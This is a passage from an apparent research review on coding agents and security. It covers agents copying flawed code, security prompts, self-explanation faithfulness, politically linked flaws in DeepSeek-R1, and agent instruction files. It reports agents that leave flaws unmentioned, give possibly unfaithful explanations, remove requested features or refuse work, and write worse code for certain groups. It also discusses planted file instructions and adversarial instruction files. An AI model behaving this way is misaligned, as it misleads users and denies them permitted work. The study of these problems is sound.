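A plain request for secure code removed only part of the gap. If agents wrote insecure code because they inferred that the owner did not care about security, the request should have removed most of it. The result fits better with copying that an agent can partly resist when it is thinking about security, though the request may have corrected a mistaken inference in some runs.

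### Flaws of an unrelated type

Sun and colleagues also ran an experiment that CASE-Bench didn't include, in which the neighbouring code has types of flaws that the new application's tests don't cover. An agent should do worse on those tests if it takes careless code as a sign of the owner's standards, but not if it only copies the code.

Sun and colleagues tested agents with secure and insecure neighbouring code from unrelated applications. They told the agents to follow the existing style, which should make any effect easier to see, but the security of the agents' code changed only slightly, and the direction differed between agents. In a second test, they put one type of flaw in the neighbouring code and counted how often exploits of each type succeeded. Neighbouring code with weak password storage, path traversal (which lets users read files they shouldn't) or cross-site scripting led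 to more flaws of the same type. When the neighbouring code had only a different type of flaw, the changes were again small and inconsistent.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that agents treat one kind of carelessness as permission for another. It is also evidence against a general association between bad code and more bad code, one possible explanation for Codex's behaviour after buggy examples.

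Both tests could still have missed a modest effect. SQL injection applies to 19 of the 24 applications, which left few unrelated neighbours to choose from. According to the study's list of flaws, 11 applications had only one or two eligible neighbours, and fewer neighbours have less influence. In the second test, the neighbours always contained a secure version of whatever the exploit was checking, so an agent could copy good code even if it had inferred that the project was low quality. The insecure neighbours also passed all their functional tests and were competent in most respects other than the missing protections, so an agent might not have detected any carelessness. A repository with exposed passwords, no tests and a README describing it as a demo would be a much clearer sign of a careless project.

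The experiment also ran only in the web setting, where even related flaws had small effects. Repeating it on the C and C++ tasks would make a carry-over effect easier to detect.

### What agents report about their own flaws

Sun's group questioned three of the agents about C and C++ code the agents had written in an insecure repository, choosing attempts where the exploit had worked. They continued the finished conversation by asking whether the new code contained any bugs. In a separate copy of the conversation, they asked the agent why it had written the code that way. They read the answers themselves and counted a bug report only if it identified the exact flaw.

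| | GLM 5.3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the flaw when asked about bugs | 69.7% | 64.2% | 75.8% | 69.9% |
| Explained the code by citing a similarly flawed site | 75.8% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 76.5% |

The agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Two models judged whether the final messages of all five agents warned about it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of its vulnerable attempts, Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents in none.

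Given the first result, missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of these flaws, because an agent that can name the exact flaw in a follow-up answer had enough information to avoid it. But the follow-up question hints that something is wrong, and the researchers did not ask it of agents that had written secure code. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell how well the agents can distinguish a real flaw from one that only sounds plausible.

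Sun and colleagues conclude from the agents' explanations that agents put consistency with the project ahead of security. This conclusion depends on how far those explanations can be trusted. They are generated by the same model that wrote the code, and may not describe how it produced that code.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that mentions a factor if changing that factor would change the decision, and leaves it out otherwise. The ETH study could test this because it both changed the related code and collected explanations, but it reports the two results separately. Matching them task by task would show whether agents cite the related code mainly where fixing it would have made their own code secure.

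Research on other tasks gives reasons both to trust and to doubt models' explanations of their answers. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that models produce convincing explanations without access to the process behind their answers. A tendency to agree with users makes the explanations more convincing. A programmer would expect to hear a reason like "I followed the project's conventions".

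Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that a model's explanation of one decision helps predict its decisions in similar cases. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what each would decide in a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors, and a model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the people at risk, it chose to swerve.

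Explanations may be more reliable in larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to classify a short text and then edit it just enough to change their own verdict. The share of edits that succeeded rose by about 12 points with each doubling in model size. When the models had to name their main reasons first, their edits looked more like human reasoning but changed the verdict less often. How a researcher asks for an explanation can therefore make it more persuasive but less accurate.

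Explanations also leave out real causes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a reasoning model's answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its private reasoning but not in the answer the user would see. So the agents behind the quarter of ETH explanations that cite no flawed site may still have copied one.

None of these studies asked models to explain code, so they give only a rough idea of how reliable the ETH explanations are. Still, the explanations are more believable than they would be alone, because they agree with an effect that the experiment had already established by changing the code. In the OpenSC runs, the agent also named its source before it wrote anything, and the log records it opening that file, which is better evidence than a reason given afterwards.

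The agents may have followed a neighbouring function without thinking about security, rather than weighing security against consistency and choosing consistency. Their explanations would be the same in either case. The near-absence of warnings fits the first possibility, since an agent that knowingly left out a check would have had some reason to mention it. GLM 5.3's reasoning is readable, so researchers could look for cases where it noticed that a check was missing and still didn't add it.

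Agents that cite a project's conventions in their explanations may be treating those conventions as what the owner wants. Existing code would then be an implicit instruction to do things the project's way. The unrelated-flaw test does not address this possibility. The lack of any clear carry-over to unrelated flaws counts only against the idea that agents take existing code to mean security doesn't matter in the project.

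Agents give existing code great weight when security is not involved. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), four agents extended repositories where the existing implementation differed from the one they would choose by default. They followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials. Copying alone would produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the agents were inferring what anyone wanted.

### Flaws over many rounds of changes

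Sun and colleagues warn that each copied flaw can become a template for the next agent, making codebases steadily less secure. They acknowledge that they studied only one step of this process. Their results also show secure code spreading, and the long-term outcome depends on whether flaws or secure code spread more.

GPT-5.6 Sol's scores allow a rough calculation. It failed in 9% of attempts with secure related code and in 58% with insecure related code. Suppose that the related code in these two versions was entirely secure or entirely insecure, that every failed attempt adds an insecure function, and that the project accepts all new code and never fixes anything. If the failure rate rises in a straight line with s, the insecure share of the related code, the chance that the next function is insecure is

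0.09 + 0.49 × s

This equals s when s is about 0.18. A project with less insecure code than that would get worse, but a project with more would get better, because most additions would be more secure than the existing code. Under these assumptions, copying roughly doubles the 9% flaw rate that the agent would have in a secure project, but the share of insecure code then levels off.

The straight line is a guess. If a single insecure example did as much harm as a whole repository of them, the insecure share would approach 58% once the first flaw appeared. The difference between one neighbour and five suggests that quantity matters, but the study compared only those two numbers. How quickly a project gets worse, and where it stops, depends on how the insecure share changes with the amount of insecure code already in the repository, which nobody has measured well.

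Some researchers have followed code through many rounds of changes, though mostly by asking a model to revise the same file. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) gave GPT-4o ten secure programs and asked it to improve each one ten times in a row, with no human review. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. The study's headline result, a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, is hard to interpret because the programs started with no known flaws. One program used parameterized queries to reach a database. Given vague requests to improve the code, GPT-4o had removed the parameters by the second round, and by the fourth it was joining strings to build the queries.

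A larger experiment found much less decline in other models. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) started from 24 programs and also used ten rounds. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the sequences ended with more scanner warnings than they began with. They then tested three other models and counted only serious warnings. These increased in 10.5% of sequences for GPT-5 Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. The average change was close to zero for all three, and slightly negative for two. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as prevalent across models, but their figures show it in only a minority of sequences for each model.

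A scanner can also miss a deleted safeguard. In one of Chen's examples, the model deleted a function that validated user input when asked to simplify the code. The queries remained parameterized, so the scanner reported nothing new. In 12.5% of GPT-5 Nano's sequences, a model that reviewed the programs found more security problems at the end than at the start.

These experiments measure whether models damage code while revising it, not whether they reproduce flaws from existing code in new code. A model can delete a safeguard without having seen a bad example.

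Other studies have had models extend their own code. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) increased the number of requests per task from three to ten in a preliminary test with 50 tasks. The share of code that was both correct and secure kept falling, but it would also fall if the models only made more functional mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), ten agents built features in 2 to 10 stages. The first stage succeeded in 62.7% of cases, but the complete feature worked in 28.5%. Part of that drop occurs because every stage has to work, and the benchmark did not test security.

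Orlanski, Roy and colleagues' *SlopCodeBench* (2026) comes closest to testing the ETH warning. Agents built a program and then extended it several times, each time starting a new conversation with only the existing code. The share of the program's complexity found in overly complex functions rose in 77% of runs, and it grew faster than in repositories written by people. Asking for good quality produced a cleaner first version but did not slow the decline. The study did not measure security. It also had no comparison in which someone cleaned up the code between stages, so the decline could come from copying poor code or from adding features to a growing program.

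Agents don't seem to apply security lessons from one task to later ones by themselves. *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) ran three agents, all using the model Qwen3.6, through 14 sequences of tasks. Each sequence began with a task for which the agents had written working but insecure code. When shown the failing security test, they fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new conversation, they wrote the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts at later tasks, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the first task.

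Keeping the fix in the conversation helped only when the later task was a variant of the same problem, where the rate of flaws fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. On a different problem with the same type of flaw, the rate was 20.0% with the fix in the conversation and 18.3% without any earlier fix. The agents seem to have used the fix as a template for similar code rather than as a general lesson, much as GPT-5.6 Sol used the MyEID function. A secure function left in a repository may therefore make later code more secure if that code closely resembles it, but do little for other code.

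## Experiments that change the request, the role or the project description

Programmers can also affect security through what they say about the job. When requesting a customer search, they can name the defence ("use a parameterized query") or ask for a result and leave the method to the model ("make it secure"). They can also just hint that security matters ("this goes live on Monday") or add a detail that should make no difference ("this is for a shop in Tibet"). In most experiments with such phrases, the model writes a program from scratch. It has no existing code to copy, so a change in security has to come from the wording.

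### Asking for secure code

In BaxBench, a 2025 benchmark, a model writes the whole server side of a web application from a description of its interface. The 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks, and the model's code has to pass functional tests and withstand prepared exploits.

The benchmark's developers publish results for three prompts. The plain prompt doesn't mention security, the second adds a general reminder to follow security best practices, and the third lists the weaknesses that the exploits target, with instructions for avoiding them. The developers call the third prompt unrealistic, because a programmer could rarely know the weaknesses in advance, and use it to estimate the most that prompting could achieve. The last two columns below are based on the results for Claude Opus 4.5 that Farinha (2026) cites in *Applying Security by Design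 at the Point of Execution*.

| Prompt | Working code | Secure | Correct but exploitable | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 18.6% | 78% |
| Weaknesses named | 80.9% | 68.6% | 12.3% | 85% |

The general reminder raised the share of secure applications by 10 points and lowered the share of working ones by only 1.5. Naming the weaknesses raised the secure share by another 2.5 points but lowered the working share by a further 3.8. With this model, a programmer who can't predict the attacks can get about four-fifths of the security gain from the one-sentence general reminder.

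A reminder to follow best practices contains no facts about the application or its weak points, so it could help only because Claude Opus 4.5 could already write many of the defences that it had left out. The model may have taken a request that doesn't mention security as a request for ordinary effort, or the word "security" may have made defensive code more likely by association. A fourth prompt, such as "Don't spend time on security", could distinguish between these explanations, since it should make the code safer only if the word has that effect.

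There is some evidence that security advice works better when it is relevant to the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tests a method that identifies the weaknesses relevant to a task and describes them in the prompt. With the small model Qwen3-8B, 94.4% of C++ programs counted as safe when the prompt described relevant weaknesses, compared with 14.1% when it described randomly chosen ones. The Java figures were 95.8% and 66.9%. This comparison did not include a prompt without security advice, so part of the C++ gap could come from the random descriptions making the code worse.

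### Lists of requirements and their cost

Farinha tested whether a list of standard security requirements would work as well as BaxBench's list of weaknesses. Most programmers could keep a list of requirements but couldn't write the list of weaknesses. He built a server that holds requirements from his own security manual, such as validating all external input, and returns those that match the task. An agent that had not seen the tests discarded any that did not apply and added the rest to the BaxBench prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 then wrote each of the 28 applications once, in a single framework.

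With the plain prompt, 26 applications worked, and 17 of them (65%) were secure. With the requirements, 21 worked, and 18 of them (86%) were secure. The number of working applications that could be exploited fell from nine to three, but the number that were both working and secure rose by only one because five more applications were broken. Naming the weaknesses in the prompt gave about the same secure share as the requirements, but produced 23 working and secure applications.

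Six applications that had worked without the requirements failed with them. Farinha attributes two of these failures to ordinary coding errors and four to code that was stricter than the task called for. For example, one application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registered a user with the password `pass1`. That failure seems more like a fault in the test. In another case, the new login page rejected any request with an extra field, and the test sent the user's name along with the email address and password. A real client program might also send the name, and its users would be unable to log in.

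In separate runs with an agent, Farinha replaced the weak passwords and similar values in the tests with acceptable ones. In one framework, the agent then wrote 20 secure applications when given the requirements and 17 with the plain prompt. In the other, it wrote 19 with each. Farinha chose these changes after seeing the results, and he also wrote the manual and decided why each application had failed, so an independent test would be useful. Sixteen of the 28 applications written with the requirements also had protections that BaxBench doesn't check, which limited how many requests a client could make or how much of the server's resources it could use. None of the applications written with the other two prompts had these limits.

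Adding a fixed list of security requirements to the prompt has also made applications written by agents more secure. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.8, write six small web applications twice, with prompts that were identical except for an added section of security requirements. Using scanners and manual review, he confirmed 51 flaws in the applications written without the section and 24 in those written with it. All 13 flaws that he rated critical or high were in applications written without it. In one of these, a task manager, the secret key for signing login tokens was written into the code, so an attacker could log in as any user.

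Each version came from a single run, and a model writes different code each time. Still, the version with the security section had fewer flaws in all six pairs, and if the section had no effect, all six would differ in the same direction only about 3% of the time. A more serious problem is that Andročec alone decided which findings were real and how severe they were. The section also resembles BaxBench's list of weaknesses more than its general reminder. Andročec wrote it without reference to any particular application, but he had designed the applications to involve risks such as file uploads and fetching web addresses supplied by users, and the section has a rule for each of these risks.

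Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each wrote 200 applications, half with a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt and half without. The requirements were based on a list of major web risks published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation. They reduced the average number of scanner findings per application from 20.1 to 13.5, with similar reductions for both agents. Nobody checked whether the findings were exploitable. Most of the improvement was in settings that a scanner can see from outside, such as missing security headers and badly configured cookies. High-severity findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

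The requirements also had a side effect that the smaller study had missed. The agents directly installed more than six outside software packages per application, up from about three. As a result, high-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344, and the total number of high-severity findings increased. Andročec traced the extra warnings mainly to three packages for storing sessions, hashing passwords and connecting to a database. In 12 applications, the agents had chosen only alternatives without the affected components, and none of these applications had a high-severity package warning. He therefore suggests naming suitable packages in the prompt.

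Some of the new packages were probably unnecessary. The specifications included applications with no user accounts, such as a page that greets visitors by the name they type in. Among 38 pairs of JavaScript applications without accounts, the agents installed a login or session package in 36 of those built with the security paragraph and 17 of those built without it. Some of these packages may have been reasonable, since one requirement was protection against forged requests from other websites, which often relies on sessions. But a human contractor told to hash passwords would normally assume the instruction applied only if the application had passwords. In at least some cases, the agents seem to have followed the requirements literally instead of working out what the owner needed.

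The paragraph did not appear to make the applications less likely to work, but Andročec checked only that they built and started, which 386 of the 400 did, and ran no functional tests. Claude Code's median time per application rose from 180 to 350 seconds. Andročec notes that a paragraph of the same length about something else would have been a useful control, because a longer and more detailed prompt might improve code whatever its subject.

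Requests for security seem to help most when a model is writing something new and can choose its own defaults. A reminder greatly improved the new web applications in the ETH Zurich study but barely helped in CASE-Bench, where models filled gaps in existing projects. Andročec points out that hints about vulnerabilities also did little in the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues, where agents add features to existing projects. He also notes that BaxBench's general reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, but not other models.

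Browser extensions depend heavily on the browser's rules about what they may read and which sites they may contact. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), models wrote Chrome extensions for 140 scenarios. The models often failed to protect sensitive browser data or connections to outside services, especially when the prompt lacked explicit security instructions.

### Roles and wording

A prompt can also describe the model as an assistant that writes secure code. Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025), in *LLM-CSEC*, gave ten models 84 requests for C and C++ programs under two system prompts. One was "You are a helpful assistant." The other described the model as "really good at keeping things safe online" and as making sure its code is secure. The researchers checked the programs with three scanners.

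This design can't isolate the effect of a role, because the second prompt also makes clear that the code should be secure. Telling a model that it is good at security also can't supply knowledge it lacks. For example, one request is for a program that stores a password in memory and clears that memory after use. The obvious C code clears it with the standard function `memset`, but the compiler may delete that call because the program never reads the memory again. To avoid this flaw, a model must have learned that compilers can remove the call.

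In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) kept the role of senior software engineer fixed and varied the rest of the system prompt. They gave 424 Python tasks involving risky operations to GPT-4o and the small model Llama 3.1-8B, and checked the code with the scanners Bandit and CodeQL.

| System prompt | GPT-4o programs with a warning | Llama programs with a warning | Llama answers without usable code |
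|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on style and format | 76.3% | 75.0% | 51 |
| Same, with a request for secure code citing named standards | 72.6% | 69.6% | 115 |
| Same, without the standards | 72.5% | 72.8% | 89 |
| Same, with a warning about malicious input | 72.0% | 65.0% | 150 |

Asking for secure code lowered GPT-4o's vulnerability rate by only about four points, and the exact wording of the request made little difference. Llama's rate fell by up to ten points, but the prompt with the lowest rate also left the most tasks without code, so the remaining tasks may have been easier to code securely.

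Urmi and colleagues conclude that security prompts change the kinds of flaws in the code more than they reduce the total. In GPT-4o's code, high-severity warnings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of all warnings, while low-severity ones rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Andročec cites a similar result from Kharma and colleagues, who tested five models and found that prompting changed the mix of flaws without significantly reducing the number of flaws.

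The conclusion may be too pessimistic about GPT-4o. These figures are shares of the remaining warnings, so the share of low-severity warnings grows whenever serious ones disappear, even if no new flaws appear. Some of the low-severity warnings may also reflect improvements. The researchers observed models replacing `os.system`, a dangerous way to run another program, with the safer `subprocess`. Bandit gives a low-severity warning for almost any use of `subprocess`, so a program can become safer and still count as flawed.

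A closer look at 15 tasks suggests that GPT-4o responded strongly to the request for security. Many of the tasks ask for something dangerous, such as running text typed by the user as code. With only rules on style and format, GPT-4o removed or replaced the requested feature in 3 of the 15 tasks. When the system prompt also asked for secure code, it did so in 9 or 10. A user who needed the feature would count this as a failure. Llama removed or replaced the feature in 3 or 4 tasks when asked for secure code, compared with 1 under the style and format rules alone.

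Small changes in wording can also affect the security of the code, even when the request doesn't mention security. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) took 150 requests for code and made thousands of versions, each with one word, phrase or clause removed. Three open models responded with 40,230 programs in C, Java and Python. Flaws became more common when the deleted words were in the opening clause or near the end of the request, and when they stated a condition or linked two ideas.

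Deleting a phrase changes what a request asks for as well as its syntax, though Cicalese and colleagues describe the result as an effect of syntax. If a programmer asks for a function that "finds a customer by email if the user is logged in", deleting the last six words also removes the requirement for a login check. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models depend on the information in a request than that they react to its grammar. To test grammar, the researchers would have to rearrange sentences while preserving every requirement.

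*Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) finds that models introduce more vulnerabilities as requests become less clear, complete and consistent. Missing information could explain this, but a muddled request might also suggest that its author has low standards, as misspelled comments might have done in Pearce's experiment. Testing requests that state every requirement in a careless tone would help to distinguish these explanations.

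### Hints about purpose and expertise

Programmers often mention what code is for, such as a prototype, an internal tool, a homework exercise or a production system. These descriptions come closest to an implicit instruction, because the model has to infer how much security the project needs. Controlled tests of them are hard to find, although it would be easy to change one word in a request.

Models sometimes write as if they have assumed what the code is for. Morkonda and colleagues describe a model that wrote insecure code and added a comment calling it "HIGHLY insecure in a real application". The comment implies that the program is only an example. The model may have inferred this from the request, or it may have reproduced a pattern common in programming tutorials, which often use an insecure shortcut and add a warning.

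The last system prompt that Urmi and colleagues tested warns that untrusted users may have access to the code. This hint about deployment made almost no difference to GPT-4o, but the prompt already asked for secure code, so the hint might have had a larger effect on its own.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes closer to a proper test. The security company told models that they were writing code for organisations or settings such as a bank, a healthcare provider and "a highly sensitive environment". If models infer how much security a project needs, these descriptions should make the code safer. The article gives no separate vulnerability rates for these descriptions because it concentrates on political references.

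A useful test would have to distinguish safeguards that take extra work from those that don't. A parameterized query takes no more effort than one built by joining strings, so even a throwaway prototype should use it. Locking an account after several failed logins takes extra work and can reasonably wait. Good prototype code would therefore leave out the lockout and keep the parameterized query. If the word "prototype" also led to queries built by joining strings, the cause might be a wrong inference about what the owner wants, or an association between the word and careless code.

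Hints about a user's expertise are more ambiguous. A user who says they are new to programming may want short code that is easy to follow, which would make a model more likely to leave out safeguards. But a beginner is less likely to notice a missing safeguard, so the code should be safer by default. An experiment would need to assess both the code's security and any warnings in the explanation, because a simple program with a clear warning might serve a student well and still be dangerous if the student puts it online.

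### Descriptions that are irrelevant to the task

CrowdStrike mainly wanted to find out whether politically sensitive words would affect code that had nothing to do with politics. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025. They ran the published model directly, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. The system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, then added a phrase such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The researchers ran every combination of 50 coding tasks and 121 system prompts five times, which produced 30,250 responses per model.

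DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added description, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43%. CrowdStrike describes it as an increase of almost 50%, and says elsewhere that political topics raise the likelihood of severe flaws "by up to 50%". Readers could easily mistake the 50% for the share of code that was vulnerable, which was 27.2% with the Tibet description.

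The example is also statistically weaker than it looks. Five runs of 50 tasks make 250 responses per description, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable responses. If the baseline also had 250 responses, 47 or 48 of them were vulnerable. If the responses are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 3% of comparisons. Across 120 descriptions, we would expect three or four such gaps even if no description had any effect. Picking out one of the largest gaps also tends to exaggerate the description's effect.

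The case for a real effect therefore depends on the broader pattern. CrowdStrike reports that code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. The published lists suggest that each topic appeared in 12 versions of the prompt, which would give 3,000 responses per topic, enough to detect a fairly small effect. But in the article, CrowdStrike doesn't give the combined rates, name the statistical test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

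A language model judged the code, scoring each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the responses on the same scale, and the model had correctly classified 91% of them as vulnerable or not. Random errors would only make a real gap look smaller, but the model's scores may also have been influenced by the political references, which could appear in the code's comments or in text shown to users. The sample of 85 was too small to test for this, with fewer than one response per version of the prompt. Running exploits, or removing these references before judging, would have avoided the problem.

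CrowdStrike also gave DeepSeek-R1 a more elaborate request, to build a website for a Uyghur community. The model built a working site, but anyone could open its administration page. Every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely or without any protection. When the researchers asked for a football fan club's website instead, the flaws were much less severe, though the article gives no counts for that request. The Uyghur request combined several sensitive terms, so the example can't show which of them mattered.

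CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits from attention to risks in AI tools. This makes the details missing from its article more important, though it isn't a reason to dismiss the experiment. The article lists the descriptions but not the 50 tasks or the result for each description. It also gives no figure for an industrial control system without a location, or for one based in the USA. Without those two figures, a reader can't tell how much of the 8.2-point difference came from mentioning Tibet and how much from the industrial setting, which could lead a model to write a different kind of program.

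The researchers say they lack the information to explain the result. They think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. They suggest that training it to follow the Chinese government's political line led it to associate those groups with negative qualities, and that this affected its code. They compare this to emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

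That would be an effect of association. If the model were inferring what the project needs, it would be expected to write safer code, since a Tibetan or Uyghur organisation is a plausible target for hackers. Or the model may have been less willing to help. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole program. In one of these cases, it wrote in its reasoning that helping the group "might be against policies". A weaker form of the same reluctance could lead it to write careless code. Its reasoning is readable, so researchers could check whether it mentions the group more often before writing vulnerable code than before writing secure code.

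Independent replications seem scarce. DeepSeek has since released newer models, which may behave differently. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Because both models are freely available, another group could repeat the experiment with exploits and publish the results for the same industrial system described as being in Tibet, in the USA or with no location given.

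## Instruction files and the authority of text in a repository

Coding agents load a project's instruction file at the start of every session, before they have read any code. Anthropic's Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md, and many other agents look for AGENTS.md. In the web shop of the running example, the file might contain these lines:

```markdown
- Run `make test` before you finish.
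- Use parameterized queries for every database call.
- Only billing staff may read customer records. Call `require_billing()` first.
```

Lines in an instruction file have more authority than ordinary project text, because somebody wrote them for agents to follow, but less than the user's request. The user may never have read the file, which could come from a colleague, a template or a stranger's proposed change to the project, and whoever wrote it did not have the present task in mind. Under the AGENTS.md conventions, an explicit request from the user overrides every instruction file. Folders can have their own files, and the one nearest to the code takes precedence.

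Most instruction files don't mention security. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) cites two earlier counts. One found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 instruction files. The other examined 12,110 rule files for the Cursor editor and found that about 4.4% of the instructions its researchers sorted by topic concerned security. So in most projects, an agent has to infer the owner's views on security from other sources.

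### Rules without enforcement

An agent may ignore even a clear security rule in an instruction file, because the rule is only text that the model reads. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) point out in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* that Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration. Claude Code also has built-in controls, such as permission rules that block a command before it runs.

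Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files to find out how many of their security rules Claude Code's built-in controls could fully enforce. A language model picked out the rules and looked for a matching control, and two security practitioners checked a sample. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a match, depending on how close the match had to be. Claude Code can enforce a ban on running `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public, because it can recognise the command. But it can't enforce a ban on logging customer secrets, because that requires judging what counts as a secret. The files came from the top results of a GitHub search, so they may not be typical.

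Such controls are especially poorly suited to rules about the code itself. A permission rule can't check whether a new query is parameterized, as the second line of the example file requires. A team needs a scanner or a test to check whether the agent followed that line.

### OpenAI's rules for text in files

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the developer whose application uses the model, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A coding agent reads a repository through its tools, so under this rule alone it would not have to follow any instructions there.

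The October 2025 version adds guidance for coding agents. A user who asks for a new feature implicitly gives the project some authority, so the agent should follow "instructions in AGENTS or README files as well as relevant code comments". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* call this a clarification and limit it to cases where following such instructions fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to the rule, though both mention minor edits without describing them.

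OpenAI limits this delegated authority by telling its models to ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and carry little risk. If an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and "loudly call out the assumption" in its final answer. An AGENTS.md file in the current directory also deserves more trust than a stray text file in a downloads folder.

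In one of the examples, a user tells the model to follow the security procedures on a company wiki. The page includes an order to switch off two-factor authentication. The model should question that order before acting on it, even though the user told it to follow the page.

All of this describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it.

### A project that never checks its input

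Suppose an agent has to add a function to a project where none of the forty existing functions checks its input. The agent could leave the check out to match the others, add it, or tell the user about the problem. The rules on borrowed authority don't cover this choice, because they apply to instructions, and a missing check is not an instruction.

Under a more relevant passage, the model should look beyond a request's wording and consider the "plausible implicit goals and preferences" of everyone affected, including third parties. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also treats incomplete requests as a particular concern for agents, which must fill in details themselves while controlling side effects. A request that doesn't mention security is incomplete in this sense.

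Taken alone, the passage could support either choice. An owner with forty functions in one style probably wants the next one to look similar, but probably also wants to keep strangers out of the customer table, as do the customers. OpenAI's instruction to assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" favours the safer choice, since such a person would rarely object to one extra check. OpenAI also tells its models to stay within the agreed scope, and a request for one function doesn't authorise a rewrite of forty others. The most natural reading is that the agent should write the new function safely, leave the old ones alone and tell the user about them.

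A rule in AGENTS.md to leave input checks out of internal functions makes the case harder, because many sound designs check input only once, where it enters the system. The rule may be good engineering or a serious mistake, depending on whether that check exists. An agent can often find out by reading the code that calls the function. If nothing checks the input before it reaches the function, following the rule is no longer low-risk, and the agent should either ask or make a choice and report it.

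OpenAI's own models fell well short of this in the ETH Zurich experiments, where they often copied code that lacked a check and never warned about it in their final messages. An instruction file could make such copying worse just by telling agents to follow the existing style.

### Files that discouraged defensive checks

In October 2026, Santos de Moura and colleagues tested what happens when an instruction file gives bad advice. They took 36 C and C++ tasks from SecRepoBench, covering 12 types of flaw. For each type, they wrote two instruction files that presented the relevant defensive checks as poor engineering, without mentioning security. In the milder file they recommended leaving the checks out, and in the other they insisted on it.

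The three agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent attempted every task once without an instruction file and once with each version of the file. The researchers judged the code with the benchmark's own tests.

The files changed the share of secure completions by -8 to +6 percentage points. Four of the six changes were improvements, and the forceful version was not consistently worse than the mild one. The share of completions that passed the developers' own tests stayed between 80% and 92%.

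Results on individual tasks changed more than these averages show. The researchers made 204 comparisons between completions of the same task with and without a file. In 30 of them, only one completion was secure, and it was the one written without the file in 15 cases and with the file in the other 15. If the file were harmful, the secure completion should have been the one written without it more often, whereas an agent that writes different code each time would produce a roughly even split.

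An even split doesn't prove that the files had no effect. For a single agent, the smallest change the researchers could have distinguished from chance was six of the 36 tasks, or 17 points, and only if no task changed in the opposite direction. Combining the three agents and both versions gives a better estimate. The net change across the 204 comparisons was zero, with a margin of error of roughly six points either way, or more if the agents tend to fail on the same tasks. An average loss of 25 points is therefore very unlikely, but a loss of five is quite possible and would matter to a company whose agents write thousands of functions.

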